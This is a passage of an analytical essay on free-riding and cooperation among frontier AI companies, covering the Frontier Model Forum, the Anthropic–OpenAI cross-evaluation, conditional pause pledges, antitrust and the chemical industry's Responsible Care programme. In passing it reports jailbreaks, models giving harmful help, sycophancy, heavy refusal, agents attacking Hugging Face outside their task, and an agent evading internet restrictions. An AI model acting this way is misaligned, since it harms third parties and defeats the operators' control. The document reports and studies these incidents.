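The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists the same six members. xAI is not among them, although its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) refers to the Forum's best practices on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three criteria that a company must meet to join. One is that the company can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can meet this criterion while some months behind the leader. The Forum says it chose a broad definition so that more companies could contribute.

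The applicant also needs a track record on safety. It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish its guidelines for assessing them, and support safety research, including evaluations by third parties. It must also show that its internal safety reviews could delay or suspend a release.

Finally, the company must have "clear intentions to contribute", which means committing to take part in the Forum's workshops and activities and to support its work financially for at least three years. The three-year minimum makes it harder to join, collect what the others have produced and leave. But the commitment covers only money and attendance, so a company could keep it without ever warning the others about a threat. The published criteria also include no review of members after they join.

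The members govern the Forum themselves. Each voting member appoints one director, according to the Forum's first tax return, as reproduced on Siviq, a website with data on non-profits. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* names six directors, one from each company, most of whom work on policy or public affairs. If a company fell short, the complaint would go to a board on which that company has a seat. Self-supervision can work, as it did for the Spanish irrigators, but they could see who was taking water. A director from one AI company has no direct view of what another company's security team has found and kept to itself.

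### Fees

Membership fees fund the Forum. Its annual report lists operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. Its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024 records the whole $2 million as membership dues. Neither document shows how much each member paid.

Equal fees of $500,000 would fit both totals, with four members paying in the first year and six in the second. The tax return also shows that someone owed the Forum exactly $500,000 at the end of June 2024. But this is only a guess from arithmetic, and unequal fees could add up to the same totals. Amazon and Meta also joined shortly before the first financial year ended, so their fees would have to count towards the following year.

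Either way, the amounts are tiny for companies of this size. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each have yearly revenue of well over $100 billion, so the Forum's entire income in 2025 was less than 0.003 percent of any one company's revenue. Even for a company with revenue of $10 billion, a fee of $500,000 would equal about 26 minutes of sales. A flat fee would take a larger share of a small member's revenue than of a large one's, but at this level neither has much reason to resent it.

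Money does not seem to have limited the Forum at first. It spent $1.03 million in its first financial year, about half its income. Its executive director started in October 2023 and its first other employee in March 2024, so for much of the year it had hardly any staff to spend the money. About a fifth of the spending went on legal fees. According to the annual report, 55 percent of spending went to programmes in 2024 and 61 percent in 2025, and most of the rest went to administration.

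Fees are the easiest contribution to verify, because the Forum can see who has paid. But a member that wanted to free-ride would gain almost nothing by withholding its fee. It would gain more by keeping its best researchers off Forum work or by not sharing the flaws it finds.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's founders set up a separate fund for outside research. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page dates it to October 2023 and lists eight supporters. They are the four founding companies and four philanthropic donors: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, an individual. The annual report puts the fund at $12 million.

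In its first round of grants, the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on tests of biological risk, methods for assessing dangerous abilities, and ways to identify deceptive behaviour in AI. In the second, in November 2025, it gave just over $5.2 million to 11 recipients and added cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The two rounds total about $9.2 million, but the executive director's letter in the same annual report puts the amount allocated at more than $10 million, and the Forum does not explain the difference. The Forum took over the fund after the Meridian Institute, the non-profit that ran it, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to further research.

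One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio built to measure whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. It has 322 questions, with original micrographs and photographs, and is available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. The test is close to the best-shot case, since it works just as well for a company that paid nothing towards it.

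The fund's page mentions no contribution from Amazon or Meta. This may be because the Frontier Model Forum announced the first grants about seven weeks before it announced the two companies as members. All six members probably share some of the fund's cost now, because the Forum uses fees to pay the staff who manage it. The annual report also mentions direct funding to grantees outside the fund, but doesn't identify which members provided it.

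When Amazon and Meta joined, the Frontier Model Forum announced that they had committed to "meaningfully contributing" to its mission, but it gave no sum. Without an agreed share, nobody can tell whether either company has fallen short. The founders' shares are also unknown. The published record doesn't show whether the four founding companies or the four philanthropic supporters gave most of the $12 million.

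The fund has also grown little, if at all, since its launch, when the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put it at more than $10 million. It looks like a single donation that the Forum has been spending down. Groups in laboratory experiments tend to contribute less with each round, but the Forum has not published yearly contribution figures that would show whether companies do the same.

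### Staff time and published guidance

Anyone can read much of the Forum's output. Its biology group met every two months with experts from inside and outside the member companies. These meetings informed three briefs on how to classify biological safety tests, how much of their results to disclose, and when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. Other briefs and technical reports cover security and companies' safety frameworks, which state what risks the companies will accept and what they will do about them.

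These documents depend on the members' employees, whose time is harder for a company to spare than $500,000. The annual report does not give the number of people or hours each company provided. Even a full list of hours would be hard to interpret, since an afternoon with the person who designed a company's safeguards may be more useful than a month with someone who only takes notes.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* shows how little outsiders can infer from public announcements about what each member contributed. The framework rates jailbreaks, which are repeatable ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. The announcement quotes people from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but nobody from Meta. Only the people from Amazon and Google DeepMind say outright that their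 company contributed, while the person from Anthropic thanks security experts across the member companies. Meta's staff may still have worked on the framework, and the other five companies may have contributed very different amounts.

The framework could make contributions easier to compare. It scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how wide a range of capabilities it opens up, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The Forum intends the scores to help companies decide which flaws to fix first, but they could also show that a member that reported one severe jailbreak had contributed more than a member that reported 20 trivial ones. That would require different assessors to rate the same jailbreak similarly, and the Forum says it is still testing whether they do. It is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

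### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all six members signed a voluntary agreement to warn each other about dangers specific to frontier AI. Before that, the Forum had arranged some briefings on work that members had already published, such as jailbreaks found by Anthropic and OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories of information that members may share:

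- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt a model's training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including details of who is behind them
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to assist with biological weapons, mount cyberattacks or act autonomously.

The agreement also limits what recipients can do with the information. The May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. If one company reports a new jailbreak, the others may add it to their tests, use it to generate training examples that fix the weakness, look for signs of it in their own traffic, plan how they would respond to an attack, or study it in safety research. They may also use it to improve their safeguards, threat detection and internal policies, or to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems. They may not use it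 to win the reporting company's customers or to make their models more capable in general.

These limits reduce a company's exposure when it shares information and others do not. That exposure is one of the five factors in Askell and colleagues' account of cooperation. The limits protect a company least when it shares information about capabilities of concern. If it reveals that its unreleased model can do something new and dangerous, its rivals learn that this is possible and can hardly avoid using that knowledge when they plan their own research. The brief describes no procedure for checking how recipients use what they learn.

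Two public accounts describe the first year. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of the kinds covered, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said the Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. In May, the Forum added that the shared information had led to concrete improvements across member companies.

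Both accounts come from the Forum and neither includes a number. They are consistent with all six companies reporting flaws every week, but also with two companies doing nearly all the reporting while the other four mostly read the reports.

| Contribution | What the Forum publishes | What it does not publish |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Yearly total | Each member's payment |
| AI Safety Fund | Total, names of supporters, grants | Amount from each supporter |
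| Staff time | The finished documents | People or hours from each member |
| Shared information | Categories, permitted uses, a few examples | Number of reports from each member, any minimum, any penalty for sending none |

The members may have private rules that fill some of these gaps, and their cooperation depends on what they can observe about each other rather than on what is public.

### The temptation to keep quiet

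Companies that exchange warnings have a stronger reason to free-ride than players in the four-member game had. A player got back 0.4 of each unit they put into the common pot, while a company that reports a flaw gets almost no direct benefit because it already knows about the flaw.

Suppose that each of six companies finds ten flaws a year that affect all their models. Reporting a flaw costs a company 1 unit in staff time and commercial risk, and each of the other five gains 0.5 units from the warning. A report therefore costs 1 and produces 2.5. If each company reports either everything or nothing, the yearly results are as follows:

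| Companies reporting | Each reporting company gains | Each silent company gains |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | – |
| 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | −5 | 10 |

A company is always 10 units better off staying silent, and once half the companies do so, those still reporting gain nothing from the exchange.

However, because the warnings are a club good, the reporting companies can expel a silent member, which would drop from 25 units to 0 while the others would lose nothing. The threat works less well against a member that shares a little, because that member knows the others are slightly better off keeping it. If the sixth company reports one flaw and hides nine, it gains 24 units, and each of the other five gets 10.5 units with it in the group and 10 without it.

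An agreed minimum would help if the members committed in advance to suspending anyone who fell below it. With a minimum of eight reports, the sixth company would gain 17 units by complying and nothing if the others suspended it. But a simple count could penalize a small company that reports only two flaws because it found only two, while a large one can pad its total with trivial flaws. In its May brief, the Forum warns, in a different context, that vague mandates can bury participants in low-value information.

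A useful record would therefore include how severe each flaw was and when the company found it. Without the date, a company could fix its own model, wait several months to report the flaw, and have the report count as a full contribution even though other members had been exposed in the meantime. Members can't tell from the report alone when the flaw was discovered. Someone would have to check the report against the company's internal security logs, which the company would be especially reluctant to show a rival.

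There are good reasons not to publish such a record company by company. The member that reported the most flaws might appear to have the least safe models, and attackers might learn where to look. The Forum argues that sharing soon loses its value if participants fear that it will bring regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. It also warns that companies would share less under rules that automatically required them to report to a regulator any concern they shared with other companies.

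But these arguments do not apply to totals. The Forum could publish how many reports it handled in a year and how many of the six members sent at least one serious report, without naming them. Outsiders could then tell whether the exchange was active.

### Warnings for non-members and copying by outsiders

The Forum plans to pilot the information exchange with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. Since protection against misuse is only as strong as the weakest company's safeguards, members protect the public better by sharing warnings even with companies that pay no fee.

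Giving outsiders the same warnings as members makes exclusion a weaker threat, because a member that dislikes the fee or the workshops has less reason to stay. The Forum could avoid this by requiring participants in the pilot to send warnings as well as receive them. An outsider that reported serious flaws would then contribute more to the exchange than a member that paid its fee and reported none.

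xAI draws on the Forum's published red-teaming practices, but the Forum publishes its guidance to spread it, and xAI never agreed to pay for it. This would be free-riding only if every frontier developer were expected to help fund the Forum. Some people may expect that, but the Forum has not announced any such rule.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another company's model, can look like free-riding, but it takes a private product rather than the result of a shared effort. It can save much of the cost of developing the same abilities, and the other company has good reason to object, especially if the copier conceals its identity or breaks the terms of service. An outsider that does this, however, has no agreed share that it is failing to contribute. If one Forum member distils another's model, it may be breaching a contract, but this does not affect what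 either company owes the Forum.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum can free-ride on each other's efforts to prevent their models from being copied through distillation. The Forum's three published categories of shared information do not mention distillation, although large numbers of queries from disguised accounts could plausibly count as a threat. If members pool the signs they use to recognise such accounts, a member that uses the others' lists but never adds to them is free-riding. Better detection and legal action are the natural remedies for copying, but to address the free-riding, members need a way to see what another member has withheld.

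### When companies withhold safety research

Companies also choose how much of their safety research to publish. A paper on a new safeguard can reveal how a company trains its models, and a paper on a new danger can bring bad press. One participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggested that the Forum could help by giving companies a private channel, because their lawyers and press officers might agree to share research on extreme risks with other AI companies even when they would not agree to publish it.

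A common argument on the other side is that a serious failure at one AI company would hurt them all, because customers would lose trust in the technology and governments might restrict it. On this view, a company that helps a rival avoid an accident is protecting its own sales. But an accident can also send the rival's customers to its competitors. Sharing a finding pays only if

*r* × (*H* − *G*) > *s*,

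where *r* is the reduction in the chance of an accident at the rival, *H* is the harm that the accident would do to the company with the finding, *G* is what that company would gain from the rival's departing customers, and *s* is the cost of sharing.

Suppose a company has a finding that would lower the chance of a serious accident at a rival by 2 percentage points. If the accident would cost the company $500 million in lost trust and bring it $200 million in new customers, sharing the finding is worth $6 million to it. It should share if the commercial advantage it gives up is worth less than that. If the accident would instead bring in $600 million in new customers, the company would expect to lose $2 million by sharing, even if sharing cost nothing.

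The argument from shared harm is therefore strongest for disasters that would discredit the whole industry. It is weaker for ordinary faults, such as a chatbot giving bad advice, which may just make a competitor's product look better. This fits the Forum's narrow focus on severe risks. A private channel also makes sharing more likely by lowering *s*, since the company avoids public criticism and recipients accept limits on how they use the finding. But the finding is still as useful to a rival, so a private channel will not lead a company to share research it regards as the core of its commercial advantage.

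Some research should stay private for reasons other than profit. The AI Safety Fund paid for a second biological test, with about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. According to the Forum's annual report, its publication is awaiting a review of whether the material could itself be dangerous. The Forum's brief on biological tests divides results into those suitable for the public, those for trusted experts only, and those a company should keep to itself. The number of papers a company publishes would therefore be a poor measure of its contribution, since a company could score well with a dozen harmless papers but get no credit for privately warning its five partners about its most dangerous finding of the year.

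## AI companies' safety pledges that depend on what rivals do

A company that delays a model for safety reasons gives up sales and research time. Its rivals benefit from the added safety and can use the delay to catch up. AI companies have therefore made many of their promises of restraint conditional, in some cases on what their rivals do.

### A trade of model tests

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and each published its results on 27 August. Each company tested models the other had already released and relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that the other's tests could run.

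Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe Anthropic's half of the exercise. A version of Claude, Anthropic's model, held thousands of simulated conversations with four OpenAI models, and another Claude scored them. The reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, and often gave detailed help with harmful requests, such as those for improvised bomb recipes. In most of these cases the simulated user only had to ask. Every model except o3 was to some degree too ready to flatter or agree.

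OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more things up.

Each company contributed staff time and let a competitor publish its flaws. Because they published together, neither had to go first and hope the other would follow. They also exchanged results beforehand to avoid serious misunderstandings.

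The contributions were not quite equal. OpenAI's report quotes long passages of the Claude models' reasoning, while Anthropic could not use tests that required access to the OpenAI models' private reasoning. Bowman and colleagues mention this limit on their method without complaint.

The companies also gave up fairly little in the exchange. Neither gave the other access to an unreleased model, so no result could delay a launch, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the reports appeared. OpenAI wrote about making "future iterations" easier, but Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, still used the 2025 exercise as his example in March 2026. He suggests that the companies may have kept to public models because they feared regulators.

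Cooperation may have widened since then. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters in September 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). He gave no details, according to the Greek outlet Infocom, so it is unclear whether the work includes testing each other's models.

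### Clauses that tie restraint to rivals

OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Felstead points out that the charter doesn't define which projects qualify or how close they must be. A rival would therefore find it hard to prove that OpenAI had broken the promise.

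OpenAI's charter makes the company's restraint depend on a rival being careful. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets rules for models with dangerous abilities, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has said that it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer.

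The best argument for this clause is that people who want to misuse AI can turn to the least protected model, so stricter filters at OpenAI would annoy its customers and protect few people while a rival's model stayed unguarded. The clause may also discourage a rival from cutting its safeguards to win customers, since OpenAI could then cut its own and remove the advantage.

If several companies' pledges allow them to weaken their safeguards when a rival does, one careless release could lead all of them to do so. Suppose four companies have safeguards at level 10 and one of them drops to 4. If the other three drop to 5, each is still more protective than the offender, but the offender now needs to rise only one level to match them instead of six. Attackers who use the other three companies' models also face weaker safeguards than before.

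Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable, and earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026 with version 3.0. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

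A pledge to pause only when a company has a significant lead protects that company from falling behind. A company eight weeks ahead can pause for six weeks and keep its lead, but one four weeks ahead would end up two weeks behind. Such a pledge is a poor basis for cooperation because at most one company can have a significant lead. If two front-runners were level and both had made this pledge, neither would have to pause, even if both thought their safeguards were inadequate. A promise to pause if the other company does would at least allow both to stop.

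Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the company's reasons for staying in front in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a leading company can get others to adopt better practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get there first. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a promise that doesn't depend on what rivals do.

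The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would discover this, or why it would then stop. He adds that a company that leads in order to improve its rivals' safety practices also makes them race harder. He considers this a bad trade-off because, by his standards, Anthropic's own practices are still far from adequate.

### The staff letter and Amodei's essay

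In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The think tank IFP counts over 1,300 signatories. The signatories expect their companies to automate AI research soon and fear that the results will advance faster than anyone can control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they did not call for a pause. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

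The letter's signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Their comments show that they could sign without agreeing on much. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the arrangements voluntarily before the government stepped in. The letter is good evidence that people at rival companies see the same collective action problem, but signing it did not oblige any company to slow down.

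In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their assigned task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

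His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits on the pace of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Slowing down was part of the second step, which needed the cooperation of other companies and, for some forms of coordination, government support.

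OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay and promised to match the evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed it, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down and citing Meta's delay of a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

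Altman thus matched the one step Anthropic had already taken. This looks like conditional cooperation, but it gives little evidence of whether OpenAI would match a more demanding step, since Anthropic had not yet offered one. Musk's alternative would reduce misuse by the public but could make cooperation harder, because keeping models internal for longer would lengthen the lag that, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, lets a company build a lead in secret.

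### Weeks of delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, Amodei called this a precaution, not a response to any incident, and said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models but continued smaller research projects.

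Anthropic added a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work. He describes Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

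OpenAI had stopped some of its work earlier in the year, but it did so because of its own failures. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. In September it announced a broader pause after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

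| Step | What the company gave up | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of model tests, 2025 | Staff time and some embarrassment | The other company did the same |
| OpenAI's pause, August 2026 | Two weeks of some training | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's shelved release, September 2026 | Sales of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own test results |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | At least six weeks before training its next model | Precaution, according to Amodei |
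| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days' use of each leading model in capability research | A first step towards the law Amodei wants |

OpenAI may have lost more from its pauses than Anthropic did from its delay. But a company that stops to repair a dangerous system is also protecting itself. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of willingness to contribute, because no incident forced it and no rival had promised to follow. However, the delay was partly meant to protect Anthropic's technology from theft, which benefits the company directly.

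Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on news of the delay, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI*, a newsletter article (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading can't show what the delay will cost, and Anthropic had new models to sell during it, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it had announced on 9 November.

The 14-day wait drew more criticism. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found it so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days for six waits under the law that Amodei proposes. Others object to the whole approach. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)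 reports that Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI with Senator Bernie Sanders, wrote in response, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better."

Rivals deciding whether to match these steps would need to know that Anthropic had taken them. They can see when a company releases a model but not when it had planned to start training it, so a company could present a delay caused by late chips as a sacrifice for safety. The 14-day wait is even harder to check from outside because it concerns what researchers do with a model inside the company. Embedded evaluators could check both if they can see training schedules and records of how staff use new models.

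### Companies and countries that keep going

Amodei doesn't think voluntary restraint is enough. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes his September essay, where he prefers regulation because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". In November he argued that a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public. Regulation would also solve the problem of who moves first, since every company would have to slow down at once.

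However, US law doesn't bind Chinese companies. President Donald Trump and his adviser David Sacks both reject a slowdown, saying it would let China get ahead. Anthropic also takes this danger seriously. It argues in its paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and that they have a substantial advantage in computing power.

Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to be somewhat cautious, particularly if it keeps restricting exports of advanced chips. If the US lead were nine months (about 39 weeks), for example, a six-week delay by every US company would use up about 15 percent of it, assuming Chinese companies kept going at full speed. But they might not be able to keep up that pace. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower US progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable US models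 to draw on.

Neither argument is likely to win Chinese cooperation. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. A country is unlikely to count a rival's pause as a contribution if the rival also takes measures to hold that country back.

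### Antitrust limits on joint slowing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement, but Felstead warns that a court could readily see an agreement among several companies to pause as a restriction of output, one of the classic offences under the Act.

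A company that pauses alone therefore runs little antitrust risk, but this kind of restraint is the hardest to sustain because the company may lose ground to its rivals. It can avoid that loss by making its pause conditional on theirs, but doing so is legally dangerous.

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, describe four ways to organise a pause when tests find a dangerous capability:

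- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- Developers hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails its tests.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

The antitrust risk is greatest in the second and third versions, which depend on agreements between competitors. The first avoids such an agreement but gives no company any assurance about its rivals. The fourth provides that assurance without a deal between companies, which may be another reason for Amodei to prefer legislation.

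Existing antitrust protections do not cover a joint pause. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes a narrow exception for temporary restrictions that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, under a transparent process that others can review.

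Companies also lack official guidance on collaborating with competitors, because the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines in December 2024. According to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter article from mid-2026, the agencies sought views on new guidelines from February to May but had not issued any.

Amodei and Lehane disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. Amodei suggested that the government consider an exemption for safety cooperation. Lehane said none was needed, noting that airlines and aircraft makers have worked together on safety for decades. They may have had different activities in mind, since Lehane was describing safety work already under way, while Amodei also wanted limits on the rate of progress, which carry much greater legal risk. Kitson reports that Congress was considering a limited exemption for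 sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. This would help companies warn each other but would not let them agree to slow down.

Other critics oppose an exemption because they distrust the companies that want it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, argued that calls for stricter safety could help the leading laboratories stay ahead by letting them set everyone else's rules. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race when it proposed slowing it down.

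This objection is also about unequal contributions. If everyone pauses for six weeks, the leader keeps its lead, while a smaller company that was catching up loses six weeks in which it would have narrowed the gap. The smaller company gives up more, though both keep the same promise. A fair agreement might require the leaders to wait longer, or might apply only to models above a certain capability level. Amodei's proposed law would cover only frontier companies, which partly answers the objection but would not satisfy a company just behind the leaders.

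Antitrust law could also make it harder to exclude a free rider. Companies that slow down might want to withhold their threat warnings or their best security tools from one that doesn't. AI Central describes a dispute over a similar arrangement, Anthropic's Project Glasswing consortium, whose members use the company's Mythos Preview model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. An analysis in the journal *ProMarket* argued that giving members exclusive access to such a powerful model could violate the Sherman Act. Exclusion deters a free rider only if the company badly needs what the others are withholding, but that need also gives a court more reason to think the exclusion harms competition.

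### Suspicion and resentment

These episodes contain clear evidence of conditional behaviour, but it is much harder to find one company resenting another for free-riding.

Gomez's complaint comes closest, but he suspects the leaders of using safety to gain an advantage, not of doing too little for it. An OpenAI safety researcher who resigned in 2024, quoted by Felstead, warned that even if one laboratory wants to be responsible, others can "cut corners to catch up", which pushes everyone to speed up. That fear of being exploited would lead people to speed up even if they felt no anger. After the Hugging Face attack, Amodei had an obvious chance to blame a competitor, but he wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and mentioned similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic.

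Executives may criticise rivals more in private, since publicly criticising a rival's safety record invites scrutiny of their own company's. If a company left a shared effort it still profited from because a rival was not doing its part, that would be better evidence of resentment, since a company motivated only by profit would have stayed.

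## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme before and after outside certification

AI companies' joint safety efforts are only a few years old, and outsiders can see little of what each member does. Chemical companies have run a joint programme, Responsible Care, since the late 1980s. US law requires their larger plants to report toxic emissions every year, so researchers have been able to compare members with non-members.

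### A shared reputation

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It also hurt chemical companies that had nothing to do with the plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Other polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

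Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), suggests why the chemical industry adopted Responsible Care. Chemical companies sell mostly to other manufacturers, so the public hears about their accidents but rarely notices the benefits of their products. Drug companies also make chemicals with harmful side effects, but patients feel the benefits themselves, and the drug industry saw no need for a similar code.

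Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), describe such a reputation as a commons, like a shared fishery. They found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after the crisis than before it, and less after Responsible Care began. They also cite research on the car industry, where General Motors lost more from a recall by Ford or Chrysler than the recalling company did. A company can therefore lose more from a rival's failure than it gains from the customers who leave that rival.

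A better reputation is a public good for the whole industry, and few companies joined the effort to restore it. In King and Lenox's data, 130 of about 1,500 companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, though these were mostly large companies and owned about a third of the plants. As Olson's theory predicts, companies with a lot at stake in the industry's reputation, such as DuPont, were more likely to belong. Companies had more at stake if they were large, had well-known names or concentrated on chemicals.

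### Promises and self-reports

Responsible Care began in Canada. The US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, says it made the programme a condition of membership in 1988, while King and Lenox give the year as 1989. Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, emergency planning, distribution, and how suppliers and customers handled products.

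The codes required companies to have procedures but set no level of performance. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste but did not specify an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. According to Nash, at first only a consultant hired by the association saw how individual companies were doing. In 1996 the board set the end of 1999 as the deadline for putting all the practices in place, and began giving the names of slow companies to one of its committees. Board members and staff then urged those companies to do more. From 2000 the association ranked its 191 members on parts of their performance and circulated the list among them.

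The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did, partly because of antitrust law. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some companies reportedly resigned when the association pressed them to improve. They still benefited from whatever the remaining members did for the industry's reputation, so pressure could drive out the companies that most needed to change.

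In the mid-1990s the association added a voluntary review by a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team checked whether a company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan would work.

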